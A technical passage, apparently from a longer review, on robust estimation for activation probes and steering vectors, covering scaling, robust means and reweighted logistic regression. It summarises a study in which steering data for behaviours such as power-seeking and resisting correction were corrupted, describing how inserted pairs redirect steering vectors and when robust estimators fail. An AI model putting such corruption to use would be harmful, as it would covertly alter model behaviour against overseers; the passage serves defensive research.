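|y − p|·‖x‖/λ.

With activations of length one, this is at most 1/λ. An outlier on the wrong side of the boundary still has a large residual, but its leverage over the fit now depends only on its direction. The penalty needs retuning after scaling. If the raw activations had a typical length of 100, the equivalent penalty is 10,000 times smaller, so a λ chosen for them would be far too strong.

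Scaling vectors to equal length discards any information in their length. This loss seems small, since Aparin and Gaintseva found almost the same accuracy with and without scaling. The benefit may also be small, because Robertson and colleagues recommend equal-length difference vectors for only one of their three models. With matched pairs, scaling the differences can add noise, because pairs whose members barely differ get as much weight as any other.

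### Standardising the coordinates

Standardising the activations changes how much each coordinate counts, but it does not make the activations equal in length. In a set of 500 values, one can lie up to 22 standard deviations from the mean, so one of 500 standardised activations can still be 22 times the typical length.

Dividing each coordinate of the difference of means by that coordinate's variance works best when a few coordinates account for the high norms. *Don't Ask* (2026), which compares language models' numerical self-reports with probes, does this for directions built from 20 to 24 questions each. Gemma 3 concentrates much of its variance in one coordinate, and without the division, the separation between the two classes collapsed or changed sign over whole ranges of layers.

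Dividing by the variance also limits the influence of an outlier that is extreme in one coordinate. If the outlier's value in that coordinate is t, its contribution to the difference of means is proportional to t, and its contribution to the variance is proportional to t². For large t, the probe's weight on that coordinate shrinks like 1/t. This keeps the probe from pointing toward the outlier, but the probe also loses whatever the coordinate contributed to detection.

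Standardising is less effective at suppressing an outlier that is spread over many coordinates. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that standardising changes only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, so correlations between coordinates remain. A full covariance correction removes these correlations, but it can make the probe more sensitive to moderately distant examples.

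Bajwa and Poesio standardise activations for logistic regression but use raw activations for the difference of means. The difference-of-means probe, whose deletion effect is unbounded, therefore has no protection from high-norm activations.

### Replacing the class mean

A robust mean limits the pull of distant points while leaving the activations in their original units. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, compare several, including these:

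- The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each coordinate and averages the rest. It may drop different examples in different coordinates.
- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each coordinate.
- The median of means splits the examples into groups, ten by default, and takes the coordinate-wise median of the group means.
- The geometric median is the point m that minimises the sum of the distances ‖xᵢ − m‖.

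For the geometric median, the derivative of that sum is zero when

Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)/‖xᵢ − m‖ = 0.

Each term has length one, so an activation 100 times as far from m as the others has no more influence on m than they do. If the activations vary in many directions and lie at a typical distance r from m, deleting any one of them moves m by roughly r/n, which is about how far an ordinary example moves the plain mean.

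A worst-case bound also exists for groups. Suppose B of the n activations are bad, with B less than half of n. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) proves that the geometric median lies no farther from the mean of the good activations than

2(1 + B/(n − 2B))

times their average distance from that mean, wherever the bad ones are. For ten bad activations out of 250, the factor is 2.09. The bound rules out unlimited damage, but it does not guarantee a good direction, because individual deviations can be several times as long as θ. The likely damage is much smaller: ten distant outliers in the same direction would shift the median by only about 4 percent of the typical distance.

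*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* compares the geometric median with the plain mean of token activations in 19 models of text, images, proteins and genomes, which gives some idea of how often the choice between them matters. The two agreed closely in 15 models. In the other four, including two ModernBERT text models, a few tokens with very high-norm activations made the plain mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the median. In three of those four, they also turned the mean by 44 to 73 degrees. Trimmed means and coordinate-wise medians gave essentially the same result as the geometric median. The comparison pooled tokens from all positions, so a dataset of last-token activations would probably show fewer such cases.

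Another approach is to remove distant examples altogether. The estimator of Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*, has three steps:

1. Estimate a provisional centre.
2. Remove a chosen number of the samples farthest from it.
3. Average the rest.

Removing examples beyond a cutoff distance limits how far any remaining example can pull the average. A removed example has almost no effect, except that deleting it from the dataset may cause the estimator to remove another one in its place. Removal can also exclude a small group of unusual but valid prompts, such as those in a rare language, from the probe's training data.

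In simulations by Anderson and Phillips with uncorrupted Gaussian data, most robust means had about the same error as the plain mean. The coordinate-wise median and the median of means were slightly worse, and the estimators that trim a fixed share of the data lost accuracy when that share was large.

### Corrupted steering data

In their study of corrupted steering data, Anderson and colleagues also tested whether robust means help. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). They studied six behaviours: coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, wanting to survive and resisting correction. For each behaviour, they used 800 pairs of responses for training and another 200 for testing, and repeated each experiment three times. They measured steering by how strongly the model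 favoured the answer that showed the behaviour over the one that did not.

The corruption took the three forms described earlier: random strings, swapped labels, and pairs from another of the six behaviours (coordinated corruption). The inserted behaviour's steering vector could be similar or opposed to the intended one.

| Corruption | Plain difference of means | With Lee–Valiant means |
|---|---|---|
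| Random strings | Little loss of steering in most cases | Same as clean data up to 30% |
| Swapped labels | Often much weaker steering beyond 20% | Close to clean data, except at 40% |
| Pairs from an opposed behaviour | Weaker intended behaviour, stronger inserted one | Usually close to clean data |
| Pairs from a similar behaviour | Small, inconsistent changes, sometimes an improvement | Inconsistent |

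Steering still mostly worked when 10 to 20 percent of the data was corrupted, whatever the type of corruption. Random strings and swapped labels mainly shortened the steering vector, while coordinated corruption changed its direction. With swapped labels, the Lee–Valiant estimator restored much of the lost length but left the angle about the same. Retuning the steering strength would have a similar effect.

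The Lee–Valiant estimator failed mainly when the inserted examples showed a behaviour similar to the intended one. When the researchers inserted power-seeking pairs into the wealth-seeking data, the Lee–Valiant vector was more similar to the power-seeking vector than the plain difference of means was. The estimator had apparently removed valid examples and kept inserted ones, because distance alone does not identify which of two overlapping groups is the intended one.

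The other robust means the researchers tried were the median of means, coordinate-wise pruning and quantum entropy scoring, which looks for outliers in many directions at once. All did worse than the Lee–Valiant estimator, and most gave almost the same steering as the corrupted plain means. Applying a robust mean to the pairs' difference vectors, instead of to each class separately, usually removed less of the corruption.

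Corruption had little effect on general ability, measured with 100 multiple-choice questions on many subjects. In some tests with the two larger models, inserted pairs weakened the intended behaviour without strengthening the inserted one. The same change to the training data may therefore produce vectors that have different effects in different models.

In the worst case, one example can shift a difference of means by any amount, but this does harm only if the data contain an extreme deviation. If 160 of 800 examples are corrupted and all deviate in the same way, a single example would have to deviate 160 times as far as each of them to move the class mean by the same amount. Braun found nothing so extreme in 36 steering datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the lengths of the difference vectors had roughly symmetric, single-peaked distributions.

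The corruption study did not select prompts by activation norm, so its 10 to 20 percent figure is not a safe limit for high-norm prompts. One massive activation in an otherwise ordinary class could harm a probe more than hundreds of random strings.

### More dimensions than examples

The theory behind many robust means assumes far more data than a typical probe has. Anderson and Phillips explain that, for Gaussian data with unit variance in every direction, the guarantees promise an error of ε only when the number of examples is at least of order

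d/ε²,

where d is the number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions and an error of 0.1, this is about 410,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. With 800 examples, even the plain mean of clean data typically has an error of √(4,096/800) ≈ 2.3, so sampling noise can hide the error that a few corrupted examples add.

Too few examples can also mislead the test for corruption. Filtering methods look for a direction in which the data vary more than they should, then remove the examples farthest out along it. With plenty of clean data, the largest variance along any direction is close to 1. With limited data, chance alone raises it to about

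(1 + √(d/n))².

This is 4 for 500 examples in 500 dimensions and 10.6 for 800 examples in 4,096 dimensions. A common threshold for data with 10 percent corruption is only 1.69, so the filter treats clean data as corrupted and keeps removing good examples.

Anderson and Phillips demonstrated this failure with 500 corrupted Gaussian examples in 500 dimensions. The plain mean had an error of 2.5, while two filtering methods had errors of 13.5 and 20.8. Adding the √(d/n) term to their thresholds reduced both errors to just over 1, about what the clean examples alone would give. But for 800 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the corrected threshold is about 13, so the filters miss outliers unless the outliers raise the variance along some direction to about 13 times its normal value.

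This may help explain why quantum entropy scoring often found no outliers in the steering data, though dimension is probably not the only reason. Anderson and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with 8,068 training pairs, more than the number of dimensions, and the results barely changed. That number is still far below d/ε², but they also suspect that the activations are too far from Gaussian for these methods.

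High-norm prompts are easier to handle than the worst outliers the guarantees cover. An activation ten times as far from the mean as the rest can be detected from its distance alone, in any number of dimensions. The hardest outliers cluster in one direction at the same distance from the mean as ordinary examples, so they can't be detected that way. In the simulations with unit variance, the geometric median and a simplified Lee–Valiant estimator did much worse against such clusters than the corrected filters did.

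### Reweighting logistic regression

Logistic regression already limits the influence of examples that the probe classifies correctly with high confidence, so a robust version mainly needs to limit the influence of misclassified examples. Weights based only on distance reduce the influence of every distant example, including those that the probe classifies correctly.

One method of limiting influence reduces an example's weight according to the influence it would have if it carried the less likely label. Stefanski, Carroll and Ruppert (1985), in *Optimally Bounded Score Functions for Generalized Linear Models*, describe this method as pessimistic. For a well-fitted example, this potential influence can be far greater than the actual influence, so the method discards useful information. The most useful remote examples are near the boundary, because they help to determine the probe's weights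 along directions in which few other activations vary.

Stefanski and colleagues therefore use this fit only as a starting point. A second step reduces an example's weight only if its actual contribution to the gradient is large. They applied the method to data on 150 elderly Americans, 24 of whom received food stamps. With the logarithm of income as an input, it reduced the weights of only two people: the recipient with the highest income and the non-recipient with the lowest. Both people's labels were unlikely given their incomes.

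*Trimmed Likelihood-based Estimation in Binary Regression Models* (Čížek, 2006) shows that removing the examples with the least likely labels does not work. This removes the examples on the wrong side of the decision boundary and may leave the classes perfectly separable, in which case an unpenalised fit has no finite solution. Čížek instead trims the examples with the most extreme fitted probabilities on both sides, regardless of their labels. He also uses the trimmed fit to calculate weights for a second fit to all the data.

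He compared these methods in 500 simulated datasets of 100 examples with two inputs. In the contaminated versions, 5 percent of the examples had shifted inputs and wrong labels. The table gives the mean squared error of the coefficients.

| Logistic fit | Clean data | Nearby outliers | Distant outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.26 | 0.69 | 2.04 |
| Without examples at a large distance | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
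| Symmetric trimming | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Weights from the trimmed fit | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Removing distant examples worked very well against distant outliers and lost little accuracy on clean data, but it did not help against nearby outliers. Symmetric trimming was stable but inaccurate, because it always discarded a quarter of the data. Distance here is the Mahalanobis distance based on a robust covariance estimate, which requires more examples than coordinates. A probe with 4,096 coordinates and 500 prompts would therefore need a simpler distance or fewer dimensions.

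A more selective weight compares the label with the score. In Hung, Jou and Huang (2016), in *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities*, the weight of a positive example with score s is

σ((γ + 1)s)^(γ/(γ + 1)),

where a larger γ makes the fit more robust but less efficient on clean data. With γ = 1, a positive example at a score of 7 has a weight of almost 1, while one at −7 has a weight of 0.0009. The first-order influence of a wrong-side outlier therefore falls towards zero as its activation gets longer. An outlier exactly perpendicular to the probe keeps a constant weight, so its first-order influence still grows with its length, as it does in ordinary logistic regression.

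This method has two drawbacks for activation probes. Its loss is bounded above and therefore not convex, so it can have several minima, and the fitted probe can depend on the starting point. Also, a weakly penalised probe in thousands of dimensions may already have fitted a mislabelled example, in which case the example's score agrees with the wrong label and its weight stays close to 1.

One way around the second problem is to compute the weight from the score the example would have if the probe had not been trained on it. For a probe without an intercept, the Newton estimate of that score is

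s − h(y − p)/(p(1 − p)(1 − h)),

where h is the example's leverage. Holding out part of the data and scoring it with a probe fitted to the rest gives similar information without an approximation.

### Choosing a remedy

If you suspect wrong labels, a good first step is to check the prompts with the highest self-influence by hand. When there are too many to check, weights that compare labels with held-out scores are the best option for a logistic probe. For a difference of means, ordinary mislabelled examples mostly shorten θ, so retuning the steering strength may be enough. Scaling activations to length one helps only if the mislabelled ones are unusually long.

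When long activations have correct labels, a logistic probe that already classifies them confidently needs no correction, and distance-based weights would only discard data. For the difference of means, scaling all activations to length one or using a geometric median limits the influence of the long ones without removing them. The geometric median is better if length might carry information or if the steering vector should stay in raw units. If the length comes from a few coordinates, dividing by the coordinate variances is another option.

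With only a few dozen examples, outliers are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, and trimming a tenth of a class of 30 removes three prompts that may be valid. Scaling each example to length one is safer because it doesn't depend on the other examples. A stronger regularization penalty also limits how far one example can move a logistic probe. Neither makes up for a small sample. If leaving out one prompt changes the direction a lot, collecting more prompts will probably help more than using a robust estimator.
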